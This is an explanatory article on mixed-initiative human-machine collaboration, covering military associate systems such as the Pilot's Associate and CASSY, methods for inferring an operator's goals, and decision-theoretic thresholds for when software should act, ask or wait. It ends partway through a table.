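# Mixed-initiative human-machine collaboration: how an operator and a semi-autonomous system share problem solving

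## What an associate system is and what it means to take the initiative

In mixed-initiative collaboration, a person and a computer system solve problems together, and either may start the next step. The person, called the operator, is responsible for the result. Taking the initiative means starting a step in the joint work that nobody asked for, such as an action, a proposal or a question. Engineers developed the idea at length for military aircraft. From the 1980s they built associate systems, which are computer systems that work under an operator, cover the operator's whole task and may start actions on their own. Developers of AI agents, which use language models and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now face many of the same design questions.

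A simulated mission from the early 1990s illustrates how such a system behaves. A pilot flies alone towards a power station in the Harz mountains, on a route that avoids the known missile sites. On the way in, an unexpected surface-to-air missile site acquires the aircraft. The computer marks the dangerous stretch of the route in red, works out a way round it and offers this on a display with some alternatives. The pilot steps through them and accepts one. Later, during the attack, a second missile launcher acquires the aircraft when there is no time left for a detour. Without waiting for the pilot, the computer releases chaff and flares, which are decoys against radar-guided and heat-seeking missiles.

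The system was a British prototype, the Mission Management Aid. J. M. Davies of British Aerospace described it in a paper that Taylor and Reising (1995) published in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, the proceedings of a 1994 workshop in Cambridge. The machine took the initiative both times. The pilot kept authority over the detour, meaning the right to decide whether it happened, but the machine had authority over the flares. Eight of the nine aircrew who watched the scripted mission at a workstation thought the machine should change the route only when the pilot told it to. Three had misgivings about the automatic defences and two about the automatic arming of weapons. The aircrew did not object to the machine handling fuel and timekeeping.

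### The associate relationship

At the same workshop, Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis defined the relationship that designers of associate systems wanted as "a mixed-initiative approach to collaborative problem solving" between one or more people and a "subordinate but semi-autonomous computer system" whose intelligence and capabilities are deep and broad enough to cover a full task domain. They cited a 1990 paper by Yadrick, Judge and Riley for the definition. Each term in the definition excludes some kind of machine.

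In a mixed-initiative system, the user and the machine each lead some of the time, so a machine that only answers requests does not qualify. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (Fischer and Reeves, 1992) describes two programs from the authors' own group, only one of which takes the initiative. LISP-CRITIC suggests improvements to program code, but only when the user selects the code and asks. ACTIVIST monitors a person working in a text editor, infers the person's goal from their actions, and volunteers advice. The argument for volunteering advice is that people cannot ask about functions they do not know exist. A machine that always leads does not qualify either. MYCIN, a medical expert system, controlled the whole dialogue, asking the user questions and then returning an answer. Fischer and Reeves cite studies in which users found such programs unacceptable to work with.

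They also objected that MYCIN treats the user as a source of data for a problem that somebody else solves. In collaborative problem solving, the two parties share the decisions, and the problem itself may change along the way, since people can rarely state in full what they want before they start. Ferguson and Allen (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, use an office example to show what makes the work joint. A user tells the system, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The system could treat this as a report of a wish and reply "OK", or as news of something the user is doing on her own and wish her luck. It could also treat it as a proposal that the two of them adopt the purchase as a shared goal. The system is committed to doing any of the work only under this third, cooperative reading, which Ferguson and Allen's system chooses whenever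 it can.

Subordinate means that the operator's goals come first and that the operator makes the final decision. *Mixed initiative*, a course note by Tsovaltzi, Walter and Burchardt (2003), illustrates this boundary with an example from TRAINS, a research project on planning rail freight by conversation. The person keeps the initiative over the higher goals and the machine handles the detail. The machine may point out that a goal needs to change, but may not propose a new one. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, by Miller and Dorneich (2006), gives a moral and a legal reason for leaving the final decision to the operator. Morally, a pilot who is responsible for what the aircraft does must have final authority over it. Legally, the laws of war require a human being to authorise the use of force. There was also a practical reason, since pilots were often unwilling to use an associate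 in realistic settings unless they could control it or at least override it by cancelling or replacing what it had done.

Keeping an associate subordinate is simple with one operator but awkward with two. In a helicopter with a crew of two, an associate that helps the commander may have to pass orders to the other pilot. Miller and Riley therefore suggested that the associate should be subordinate to each operator within that operator's area of authority, and should make clear whether it is relaying a superior's order or making its own suggestion. They thought the same approach could work in an oil refinery, where thirty or more operators share a goal and a chain of command. Doctors, clerks and patients in a hospital share neither, so for hospitals they proposed many associates, each serving one person or a close-knit group and negotiating with the others, with some disputes going back to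 the humans.

A semi-autonomous machine can act without being instructed each time, within limits the operator has accepted. Miller and Dorneich noted that associates could act on communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons if the operator permitted it. How much the machine may do on its own can differ between functions, so designers speak of a level of automation, a point on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

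Covering the full task domain takes more work than meeting any other part of the definition. An autopilot holds a course very well but has no information about fuel reserves, missile sites or the purpose of the flight. An associate has to cover all of these, and Miller and Riley called getting that knowledge into the machine perhaps the largest problem in developing one. Developers had to write the same tactical plan in several forms, including one for the part that chose tactics and another for the part that ran the displays, and change them all whenever tactics or equipment changed. Honeywell built a program that learned new plans from pilots' behaviour in a simulator, which cut the time to develop a plan from about a week to about an hour. Even so, Miller and Riley came to doubt that anyone could field a general-purpose associate. Individual operators and local procedures differed so much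 that any associate in real use would have to be easy to modify.

An associate works on the same goal as the operator at the same time, and may interrupt, propose or act while the operator remains free to overrule it. A tool, such as a calculator or a moving map, does nothing useful until somebody uses it. An assistant in the everyday sense carries out the errands it is given, while an autonomous system accepts a goal and pursues it alone. Miller and Dorneich wrote that the designers chose the word "associate" carefully over alternatives such as "drone", "assistant" and "coach". Usage across the literature is less careful, so a system's label is a poor guide to how it works with the operator. The German system CASSY was called a "cockpit assistant", and Ferguson and Allen also write of an assistant, although both systems take the initiative in ways that an everyday assistant would not.

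### What the designers thought an associate must be able to do

Looking back over twenty-five years of this work, Miller and Dorneich listed the capabilities that designers had considered necessary if the machine was to be of real benefit:

- an awareness of the outside world, including the state of the operator;
- an awareness of the mission's goals and, within them, of the goal the operator is pursuing right now;
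- the ability to work out how events in the world, or a change in the operator, affect those goals;
- knowledge of what the aircraft, its subsystems and the operator are capable of;
- the ability to plan how to use those capabilities for the mission;
- the means to act, whether directly on the aircraft's systems, on the operator's displays and controls, or by recommending something for the operator to do or approve.

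They also required that anything the associate did on its own serve the operator's goals and, wherever feasible, have the operator's authorisation. The operator could give this either in flight immediately before the action or on the ground before the mission.

The list shows why an associate is much harder to build than a good warning light. The second item requires intent estimation, which means inferring the operator's current goal from actions and circumstances. If the estimate is wrong, the later steps fail too, because a sound plan for the wrong goal is of no use to the pilot. Most of the projects connected the parts through a task model, an explicit record of which tasks exist, how each can be done and which are active now. Miller and Dorneich found that the task model also helped during development by giving engineers, designers and pilots a common language for discussing what the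 machine should do.

They also warned that designing the user interface typically took five per cent or less of the work on an associate system, even though an error in any module reaches the operator through the interface. Pilots often changed their minds about how they would like to deal with an associate after even a short time with a real one.

### From Reising's proposal to the flight tests

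Miller and Dorneich trace the idea of a semi-autonomous aid for the pilot of an advanced aircraft to 1978 work by John Reising, a US Air Force psychologist. The problem was that aircraft systems were producing more data than one person could absorb in the time available, and each new sensor added to the pilot's workload, the demand that tasks place on attention and effort. By the mid-1980s, people in cockpit design were talking of an "electronic crewmember" or a "black box back seater", and the Air Force joined with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build the Pilot's Associate, an aid of this kind for single-seat fighters.

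*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a design that follows the list of capabilities quite closely. One subsystem assessed the outside world, and another assessed the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and a mission planner dealt with their effects on the plan from the pre-flight briefing. A fifth subsystem, the pilot-vehicle interface, connected the other four to the pilot.

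Sources differ slightly on when the programme began. Taylor and Reising give 1985, as do Miller and Dorneich, who also quote Banks and Lizza's date of February 1986. The 1985 date is linked to two parallel contracts, to Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, each worth about $40 million. By 1991 both teams had demonstrated a full mission in simulation. Miller and Riley claimed that nobody had seen a working associate before these demonstrations, though science fiction writers had imagined one for forty years.

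The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for attack and scout helicopters with two pilots. It cost nearly $80 million and for much of its life was the Army's largest research and development programme. Miller and Dorneich date the contract to 1995, which must be too late, since Miller and Riley were already describing their work on it in September 1994. The helicopter required a change in the design. A fighter mission runs more or less in sequence, but a helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew might do things in far more orders. The designers therefore gave more weight to the crew's goals than to scripts of tasks, reasoning that a machine can often identify the crew's goal even when it cannot identify their plan. The programme ended in 1999 after a year of live trials in a modified Apache, with more than ninety test flights.

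European work also started early. Britain set up the five-year Mission Management Aid project in 1988, France had the Copilote Electronique, and in Germany Reiner Onken's group developed assistants for pilots and car drivers. The group tested its pilot assistant, CASSY, for eleven hours in June 1994 on instrument flights from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover. CASSY updated the flight plan by itself when air traffic control issued new instructions, and warned the crew when they departed from the plan. Its developers reported, without giving counts, that it detected pilot errors, some of them deliberate, and that false warnings were infrequent and harmless.

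Miller and Dorneich estimated, conservatively by their own account, that more than fifteen major programmes in at least five countries had spent $240 million on associate systems by 2006. The two American cockpit programmes would make up about two thirds of that sum. Miller and Dorneich called Microsoft's Office Assistant, the notorious "Clippy" that shipped with its word processor, the largest and most widely deployed associate, although it had no military origins.

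### Degrees of initiative

The phrase "mixed initiative" is older than any of these programmes. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, found its first known use in a 1970 paper by Jaime Carbonell on computer-assisted instruction, about a program meant to carry on a dialogue with its students. Conversation was a natural place for the idea to start, because either party can ask a question, interrupt or change the subject, and a good tutor must be able to take questions.

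By the late 1990s the idea had spread to planning and office software. Researchers were debating whether computers should take over tasks entirely, through software agents, or give people better direct control, through graphical interfaces. In her introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst proposed mixed initiative as a more productive way to frame the question. In this approach, the person and the computer each contribute what they are best suited to, at the most appropriate time.

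James Allen's essay separates four levels of initiative that a machine might have. The sample lines below are invented for a cockpit.

| Level | What the machine may do | Sample line from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited reporting | Give critical information as it arises | "Fuel transfer from the left tank has failed." |
| Starting a subdialogue | Open a short exchange to clarify or correct something | "Which waypoint do you mean, the one before the river or the one after it?" |
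| Fixed subtask initiative | Lead on certain subtasks that belong to it from the outset | "The target time has slipped three minutes. I have added an orbit to the route." |
| Negotiated initiative | Settle with the operator, as the work proceeds, who leads on what | "You are busy with the threat on the right. Shall I take over the route?" |

At the first two levels, the operator leads throughout and the machine only interrupts. At the third level, the machine leads a part of the work that the designer chose in advance. Only at the fourth level do the operator and the machine decide between themselves who does what, according to who is better placed at the time. This requires much more of the machine, which has to estimate its own competence at the task, the operator's competence, and how busy each of them is.

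The cockpit systems sat mostly at the third level, though they also did much of the reporting that belongs to the first. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate went a little further. According to Miller and Dorneich, its pilots could in effect tell it during flight that they did not intend to attack and that it should stop trying to help them do so. The pilots were correcting the system rather than negotiating with it, but this still let the division of work shift during the mission. Moving up the scale also takes more than a better interface. When Fischer and Reeves tried to make one of their prototypes more mixed-initiative by letting users volunteer information the program had not requested, they found that it needed more elaborate knowledge structures.

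### Leading the task and leading the conversation

In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown argued that there are two kinds of initiative, whereas Allen's levels treat it as a single quantity. Whoever has the task initiative directs how the parties will reach their goal and proposes actions, while whoever has the dialogue initiative directs what they are talking about at the moment.

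Their example is a student who tells an advisor that she wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. If the advisor answers that Dr Smith does, the student still leads both the conversation and the task. If the advisor instead replies that she cannot take the course because she has not done the prerequisite in artificial intelligence, the advisor takes over the conversation by turning it to the flaw in her plan. The student still leads the task, because she has to find another way to meet the requirement herself. If the advisor also recommends that she take distributed programming for the requirement and sit in on the language course, the advisor leads the task as well.

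In a model with only one kind of initiative, the second and third replies count as the same. The difference matters a good deal in a cockpit, because "That route runs out of fuel" leaves the planning to the pilot and "Divert to the tanker" does not. A designer may well want a machine that can point out problems at any time but tell the pilot what to do only on certain matters.

Chu-Carroll and Brown measured how often one speaker leads the task while the other leads the conversation. They labelled 1,042 turns of dialogue from the TRAINS project, in which one speaker plays a manager and the other plays the planning system. In 26 per cent of the turns, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task. The opposite happened in only four turns, which fits their view that proposing an action nearly always means taking over the conversation too. The labels are not fully reliable.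 When three people coded a sample independently, their agreement on who led the task was 0.57 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their agreement on who led the conversation was 0.69. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the 0.57 to the lopsided sample, since kappa is unreliable when one answer is far more common than the other.

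They also modelled how the lead passes from one party to the other. Some utterances hand it over openly ("Any suggestions?"). Others do so by implication, as when a speaker repeats what the other has said or proposes something the listener can see will not work. The model assigns each cue a weight for the speaker leading next and a weight for the hearer, and leaves the remainder uncommitted. It then combines these with the weights from the conversation so far, using a rule from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the weights from the conversation so far are 0.6 for the speaker and 0.4 uncommitted, and that those for "Any suggestions?" are 0.8 for the hearer and 0.2 uncommitted. The rule multiplies each weight in one set by each weight in the other, discards the product that pairs the speaker with the hearer (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) because the two contradict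 each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The hearer ends up with 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62, and the speaker with 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23, so the model predicts that the hearer will lead.

On the TRAINS dialogues, the model correctly predicted the next leader of the task in 99.1 per cent of cases and the next leader of the conversation in 87.8 per cent. The task leader was easy to predict because the manager led the task in 96 per cent of the turns. A fairer measure is the gain over a simple prediction that ignores the cues. Across several sets of dialogues, this gain was 2 to 4 percentage points for the task and 8 to 13 for the conversation. People's signals about who should lead are evidently regular enough for a machine to detect some of them.

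### Where the definitions part company

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of mixed initiative, and the differences affect which systems qualify. In a 1998 paper that Jiang and Arkin summarise, Robin Cohen and colleagues described several accounts of initiative: controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising a power to perform a task, and taking over a conversation by proposing a goal. The first and third concern conversation, while Allen's definition concerns the division of labour. Each party contributes what it does best, and in the most general case they negotiate their roles as the problem unfolds. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used a broader definition, which covers any method that supports an efficient and natural interleaving of contributions from users and automated services as they converge on a solution. It doesn't require them to negotiate roles or take control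 from each other.

Jiang and Arkin, who work on robots for disaster sites, thought these definitions never made clear what an initiative is. They define it as an element of the mission, which may be as low-level as steering the robot or as high-level as choosing the goal. An initiative is mixed only if each party has the authority to step in and seize control of it from the other. They classify systems by three questions. The first is how many phases of the mission (setting the goal, planning, execution) both parties may control, from none to all three. The second is how the robot decides when to step in, which may be by reacting directly to events, by weighing costs and benefits, or by some combination. The third is how the parties coordinate the handover, which they may do openly, through tacit anticipation, by switching between these as conditions require, or not at all.

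When they applied this to sixteen systems from the literature, eight failed the first question because the human and robot did not share control of anything. Either the designer had fixed the roles or only the human could intervene. One of the eight was MAPGEN, the planner that ground staff used for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Its developers called it mixed-initiative, but the user began every planning operation. In seven other systems, the human and robot shared control of a single phase, usually the robot's movement, where the robot could brake or steer to avoid an obstacle. In the remaining system, they shared control of all three phases.

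The detour in the opening scene is a clear case of mixed initiative under Horvitz's definition, because the machine contributed a route and the pilot chose. It does not qualify under Jiang and Arkin's, because the machine could not have imposed the route. Their definition makes authority part of initiative, so a good many associate functions would fail it only because the associate is subordinate. It seems clearer to separate the two and ask of any function both who may start it and who decides. The question of who decides still matters even in the one system in their survey that shared everything. That system inferred the operator's state from physiological signals such as cardiac activity, and if it detected extreme stress or panic, the robot could take over to get the person out of danger or abort the mission. Its designers still included a rule that the human gains the initiative in any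 conflict.

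## How the machine works out what the operator is trying to do

Unlike a machine that only carries out instructions, an associate needs to know the operator's goal, because the right help in a given situation depends on it. Suppose a helicopter crew comes across an enemy vehicle. If the crew wants to slip past, it needs a map of where the vehicle can see and shoot. If the crew wants to attack, one of the pilots needs the weapons controls.

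The machine could ask the crew what they are trying to do, but answering takes attention. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) explained that the Pilot's Associate had to advise the pilot during air combat without asking questions first. Its designers therefore used evidence the machine already had, such as the pilot's control inputs, the sensor readings and the mission plan.

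### The plan-goal graph

The Pilot's Associate connected this evidence to the pilot's goals through a plan-goal graph, which Rouse and colleagues considered the key to the design. Norman Geddes, one of those colleagues, later applied the technique to business software. The patent *Method and system for dynamic business process management* (Geddes and Hosmer, 2005) describes the graph as a hierarchy. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, and below each plan are the smaller goals it requires. The branches end in actions too simple to break down further. The links run from the general to the particular and never loop back.

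In an invented cockpit example, the goal "survive the missile" has three plans below it: outrun the missile, jam its guidance, or decoy it. The decoy plan consists of two actions, releasing flares and turning sharply. A planner works down this graph from a goal to the ways of achieving it, while a machine inferring intent works up from what the pilot has just done. If the pilot releases flares, the machine can infer the decoy plan and the survival goal, because flares appear in no other plan and that plan serves no other goal. A sharp turn alone reveals much less, because it also belongs to plans for attacking another aircraft or avoiding a hill. The machine needs another action, or some fact about the situation, to tell these plans apart.

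Geddes published an early version of the method in 1985. Miller and Dorneich describe the approach in the two large American cockpit programmes as logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. The mission plan shows which goals make sense at a given moment, and the capabilities rule out plans the aircraft could not carry out.

Sensors and controls produce numbers, but the plan-goal graph works with actions, so the patent adds a concept graph, which records how higher-level descriptions depend on measured values. In a cockpit, such a graph might turn a falling altitude and a rising airspeed into "diving", which the machine could then look up among the plans.

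### Keeping track of tasks in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The helicopter programme that followed kept a running record of what the crew was doing. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describes two stores of information that all parts of the system shared. The Context Model held the current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the outside world. The Task Network modelled essentially every task a crew could perform in the aircraft. Preparing for a flight included building a version of the network that matched the mission plan.

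In flight, the system kept the network up to date in four steps:

1. New sensor data and the pilots' own actions changed the Context Model.
2. Each task had activation and completion conditions. When a change in the Context Model met one of them, the task became active or counted as done.
3. The Crew Intent Estimator compared the crew's actions, and events outside, with the plans in the Task Network. If the crew seemed to be following a different plan, it revised the network.
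4. Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the part of the system that managed the displays calculated a new arrangement for the cockpit. Often the new arrangement looked the same to the crew.

The conditions in the second step can respond only to what the sensors detect or the pilots enter. Miller shows why the third step is necessary with a scenario of about two minutes. A crew flying towards its reconnaissance area meets an unexpected threat. In the army's drill for this, called actions on contact, the crew flies so as to be hard to detect, scans the area to find out what it is facing and sends a short report. The drill is in the Task Network but not in the mission plan, so it is inactive at this point. If the sensors pick up the threat, they trigger the drill automatically.

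The helicopter's sensors cannot detect small-arms fire, though, so if soldiers start shooting at the aircraft with rifles, the Context Model does not change and no activation condition is met. The pilot reacts by manoeuvring evasively, swinging the weapons round and talking on the radio. The Crew Intent Estimator compares these actions with stored templates of what a crew typically does when carrying out a given plan. They fit the template for actions on contact, so the estimator marks that drill as active. The system has inferred the crew's goal from its behaviour, and can then infer from that goal that the aircraft is in danger.

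The rest of the system then responds as if a sensor had found the threat. The map drops most of its route markings, shows threats instead and zooms in on the area around them. A little later, the estimator infers that the crew intends to fight and activates the attack task, whose steps include choosing a firing position and selecting weapons. The copilot may then see a page of weapons controls instead of the flight instruments. The crew could see the inferred tasks on a small display and correct them with push-buttons.

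Boeing tested the system with eight pilots in a full mission simulator in February and March 1998. In these trials the Crew Intent Estimator worked only for one drill, actions on contact. The pilots thought it usually recognised the drill, with some false alarms, but this is their opinion rather than a count. The task also suited the estimator. Miller points out that the army works out its procedures exhaustively and trains its crews in them, so pilots tend to follow a script. Templates are likely to do worse where people have more freedom in how they work.

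### Putting probabilities on goals

Often several goals fit the evidence, so the machine must estimate their relative probabilities. In work for NASA's Ames Research Center, Cooper, Horvitz and Curry (1988), in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, built a prototype that tracked the probabilities of three competing pilot goals during a flight. It started with a prior probability for each goal, took account of the phase of flight, and revised the probabilities as evidence came in about the pilot's activity, radar findings or messages from air traffic control. In one demonstration, the researchers ran the same flight twice, adding two observations in neighbouring time periods to the second run, and plotted how the probabilities changed.

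In *Lumiere Project*, an overview of his work at Microsoft Research, Horvitz names his earlier research on pilots' displays among the ancestors of Lumiere, which began there in 1993. Lumiere applied the same kind of reasoning to people using office software. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes models that infer a user's needs from the user's background and actions, the state of the program, and the words of any question the user has typed.

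It is hard to infer a person's goal from single mouse clicks, so, as in the cockpit, the raw data needed translating first. A related Microsoft patent, *Intelligent user assistance facility for a software program* by Breese, Heckerman and colleagues (2001), describes a system that combines low-level events into high-level ones. For example, opening and closing three menus in a few seconds without choosing anything might become the single event "searching the menus".

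The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For each goal, the machine multiplies the goal's starting probability by the chance that a person with that goal would do what the user just did. It then divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1. In the following example, with made-up numbers, a spreadsheet user selects a column of figures together with its heading, then opens the Insert menu and closes it again.

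| Goal | Starting probability | Chance of selecting column and heading | Chance of opening and closing the menu | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format the figures | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| Add them up | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Draw a chart | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.80 |

The products add up to 0.044, so the probability that the operator wants to draw a chart is 0.035 divided by 0.044, or about 0.80. Drawing a chart was the least likely goal at the start, but after two small actions it is by far the most likely. The example assumes that the actions are independent once the goal is known. Real actions are often linked even then, and a model that ignores the link counts the same evidence twice.

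Goals also change while people work, and the Lumiere models were built to follow them over time. One simple way is to weaken old evidence. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the user has started on something new since the last action, with the new goal drawn from the starting probabilities. The probability that the user wants a chart then falls to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.66, before the machine observes anything else. Without further evidence that the user wants a chart, the estimate keeps falling towards 0.10.

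According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Lumiere prototypes were the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97. Miller and Dorneich place the Assistant's first appearance in Office 95, which appears to be a mistake. A product can leave out much of its prototype, so the Assistant's poor reputation does not show that Lumiere's inferences were bad. Users may also resent an interruption even when the system has inferred their goal correctly.

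### What bodily signals can and cannot reveal

An operator's actions show only indirectly how well the operator is coping. Researchers in augmented cognition, a field that Miller and Dorneich compare closely with associate systems, tried to measure this more directly. They used physiological sensors, including sensors of brain activity, to detect when stress, fatigue, boredom or overload left a person unable to meet the demands of the task. A computer could then change the displays or take over some of the work. The developers of the American associates agreed that such signals would be valuable but mostly left them out, partly because the sensors of the time were not good enough. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, an early exception, made them a core part of its design.

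These signals reflect the operator's state, and the same state can accompany different goals. A pilot's heart may race during an attack or an escape. The signals also cannot show whether something is wrong, because some tasks normally involve hard thinking and some agitation. A machine that tries to keep the operator's workload steady may therefore step in when the operator is working as the task requires.

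Miller and Dorneich also describe a problem that arises once the machine starts to help. Suppose the sensors show that a pilot is overloaded, and the machine takes over the radio and the route. The pilot's signals then settle because the machine is doing part of the work. A system that uses only these signals would treat the pilot as having spare capacity and hand both tasks back, although the situation is as demanding as before. To avoid this, the system needs a separate estimate of how much work the situation involves, which a task model can supply. Miller and Dorneich therefore recommend combining the pilot's signals with a task model, and warn designers against relying too heavily on inferred states or intentions.

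### Where inference breaks

Template matching, deduction and Bayes' rule all require someone to list the possibilities in advance. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) notes that assistants for pilots often rely on a plan fixed beforehand and can no longer help when an unforeseen change makes it obsolete. It proposes a method called plan recognition as planning for helicopter crews who work with unmanned aircraft. The machine uses a model of what each action achieves to work out plans for each goal the pilot might have, then checks which goal would make the pilot's actions sensible. Designers no longer have to write out every plan, but the machine still needs a set of candidate goals and an accurate model of the domain. The proposal is a first concept and has yet to be tested against a plan library.

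The calculation can give a high probability to the wrong goal when the operator's actual goal is not on the list. The spreadsheet user in the example above may have wanted to copy the column and its heading into an email. Copying is not among the three goals, so the calculation still gives a chart a probability of 0.80. The designer can add a fourth goal called "something else", but it is hard to estimate how likely any action is under a goal that nobody has described.

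An operator may also change plans partway through, which can look like a mistake from the outside. Onken's group, which had built CASSY, addressed this problem in CAMA, a later assistant for the crews of military transport aircraft. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) explains that CAMA compared the pilot's actions with two models, one of correct behaviour according to handbooks and air traffic rules, and one of the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot departed from both, CAMA used the mission's objectives and the goals of the flight plan to classify the departure as an error or a new intention. It responded to an error with a warning and a proposed correction, and to a new intention by changing its own plan to match, without the pilot having to explain anything.

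If CAMA classified a deliberate change as an error, it would keep warning the pilot and try to undo the pilot's decision. It would adapt its plan to a mistake, without warning the pilot, if it classified the mistake as deliberate. Ten German air force pilots each flew a simulated mission three times with CAMA in 1997 and 1998. Lenz and Onken report the pilots' ratings of the system but not how often it classified departures correctly.

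The machine must also be able to drop a conclusion that later evidence contradicts. The business patent by Geddes and Hosmer does this with non-monotonic truth maintenance. In ordinary logic, new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw any belief that proves inconsistent with the rest. For instance, if a plan to attack was the only reason for activating the weapons task, the task should end when the machine withdraws its belief in that plan.

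Different goals can produce similar behaviour. In the helicopter trials, the pilots' behaviour in a planned attack could resemble their behaviour when a threat surprised them, and Miller listed this among the points to improve before the flight tests. Bayes' rule shows why more of the same evidence helps little. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and sharp manoeuvres with the weapons swinging round occur in 60 per cent of surprise encounters and 50 per cent of planned attacks. Observing them raises the probability of a surprise encounter only from 0.50 to 0.55. An action that occurs mainly with one of the goals, such as choosing a firing position beforehand, would be stronger evidence. Miller also suggested the blunter remedy of inhibiting the response to a surprise threat while the crew was carrying out a deliberate attack.

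### Inferring goals from conversation

AI agents infer what users want without a hand-built task model. The agent's language model works from its context, the material it processes before producing the next step. The context may contain the user's request, the earlier conversation, files the agent has opened and notes from previous sessions. Because the model was trained on large amounts of text, it can often infer what someone making a given request is likely to want, even if no designer anticipated the request.

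This removes much of the hand-coding that held back the cockpit systems. It also gives the machine better evidence, since users can state and correct a goal in words. But the agent doesn't have to keep anything like the Task Network, where engineers could look up the active tasks and the conditions for ending them. A short request may also leave out a lot. "Tidy up this folder" could mean sorting the files or deleting the old ones, and unless the agent asks, it has to guess.

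The context can mislead the model. Chat systems usually pass on the whole conversation as one chronological sequence, including digressions and abandoned ideas, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed-Initiative Context*. The paper describes a fictional user, Alex, who practises for interviews as a data analyst and then decides to become a product manager. The system keeps suggesting programming techniques for product planning because the earlier conversation is still in its context. It also lists C++, a programming language Alex does not know, as a skill on his CV. If this error stays in the context, the system may treat it as evidence about Alex and ask about C++ in later mock interviews. Alex can tell the system to ignore something, but cannot easily check whether it has done so.

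Li and colleagues propose that people and AI manage the context together. In Contextify, their prototype, each message is a separate unit that the user can edit, delete or switch off. A map shows the conversation as a main line with branches. A new branch inherits the main line up to the point where it starts, but not the contents of parallel branches. The machine can suggest opening a branch when the topic seems to have shifted, returning to the main line when a digression is finished, or saving a piece of work for reuse. These suggestions mainly concern the overall structure of the context, though users can change any part of it. Each suggestion takes effect only if the user approves it.

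Contextify still has to infer intent. One component looks for shifts of topic, and another estimates how the user likes to organise a conversation from which suggestions they accept, reject or ignore. A wrong guess does less damage here than in the cockpit, because the user can turn down the resulting suggestion. Like the Task Network, the map provides a visible record of which lines of work are open, but the user and the machine build it as they go.

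In an exploratory study, six people each spent 15 minutes on a product design task in the Contextify prototype and 15 minutes on another in ChatGPT. They felt the need to manage the context mostly when long conversations went wrong, for instance when the AI forgot earlier material or answered a question from several turns before. One participant often forgot to open branches if the system gave no prompt, and another expected to open them much more often with prompts. One participant welcomed suggestions during brainstorming but found them a nuisance once the direction was settled. Another feared that a very active AI would leave users clicking "accept" without thinking.

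The study did not count how often either system misunderstood a request, so it cannot show whether managing the context together reduces misunderstandings. Participants valued being able to see which information was in the context. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that even users who control everything that goes into the context cannot see which parts of it the model uses to produce an answer.

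## How the machine decides whether to act, ask or wait

After estimating the operator's goal, the machine still has to decide whether to act, ask or wait. The spreadsheet program in the earlier example put a probability of about 0.80 on the user wanting a chart. It could draw the chart, offer to draw it, or leave the user alone. The best choice depends on how much effort a wanted chart would save and how much trouble an unwanted one would cause.

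*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a calculation for choosing whether to act, ask or wait that researchers still build on. Its test case was LookOut, a program that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar software. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment or look at the calendar. If it decided to help, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save. It could also ask first whether the user wanted an appointment, or do nothing until the user clicked its icon.

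LookOut's probabilities came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Its first training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut's task was easier than Lumiere's because LookOut only had to detect one kind of goal.

### The threshold for acting

If there is one possible goal, the operator either has it or does not, and the machine either acts or does nothing, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the operator.

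Two differences between these utilities settle the matter. The gain, b, is how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the operator has the goal. The loss, c, is how much worse it is to act when the operator does not. If p is the probability that the operator has the goal, acting brings an expected gain of p × b and an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. These are equal at the threshold

p* = c / (c + b)

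and the machine should act when p is higher than this.

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the operator has the goal and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8 in those same two cases. Doing nothing still has some value when the operator wants help, because the operator can do the job by hand. Then b is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and c is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the harm an unwanted action does (c) to the good a wanted one does (b). If the two are equal, the machine should act whenever the goal is more likely than not. If the harm is nine times the good, the goal must be at least 90 per cent likely.

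### Asking first

A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is also worth less than simply doing what the operator wanted. Adding it to the example gives three options:

| What the machine does | Value if the operator has the goal | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Asks | 0.85 | 0.60 |
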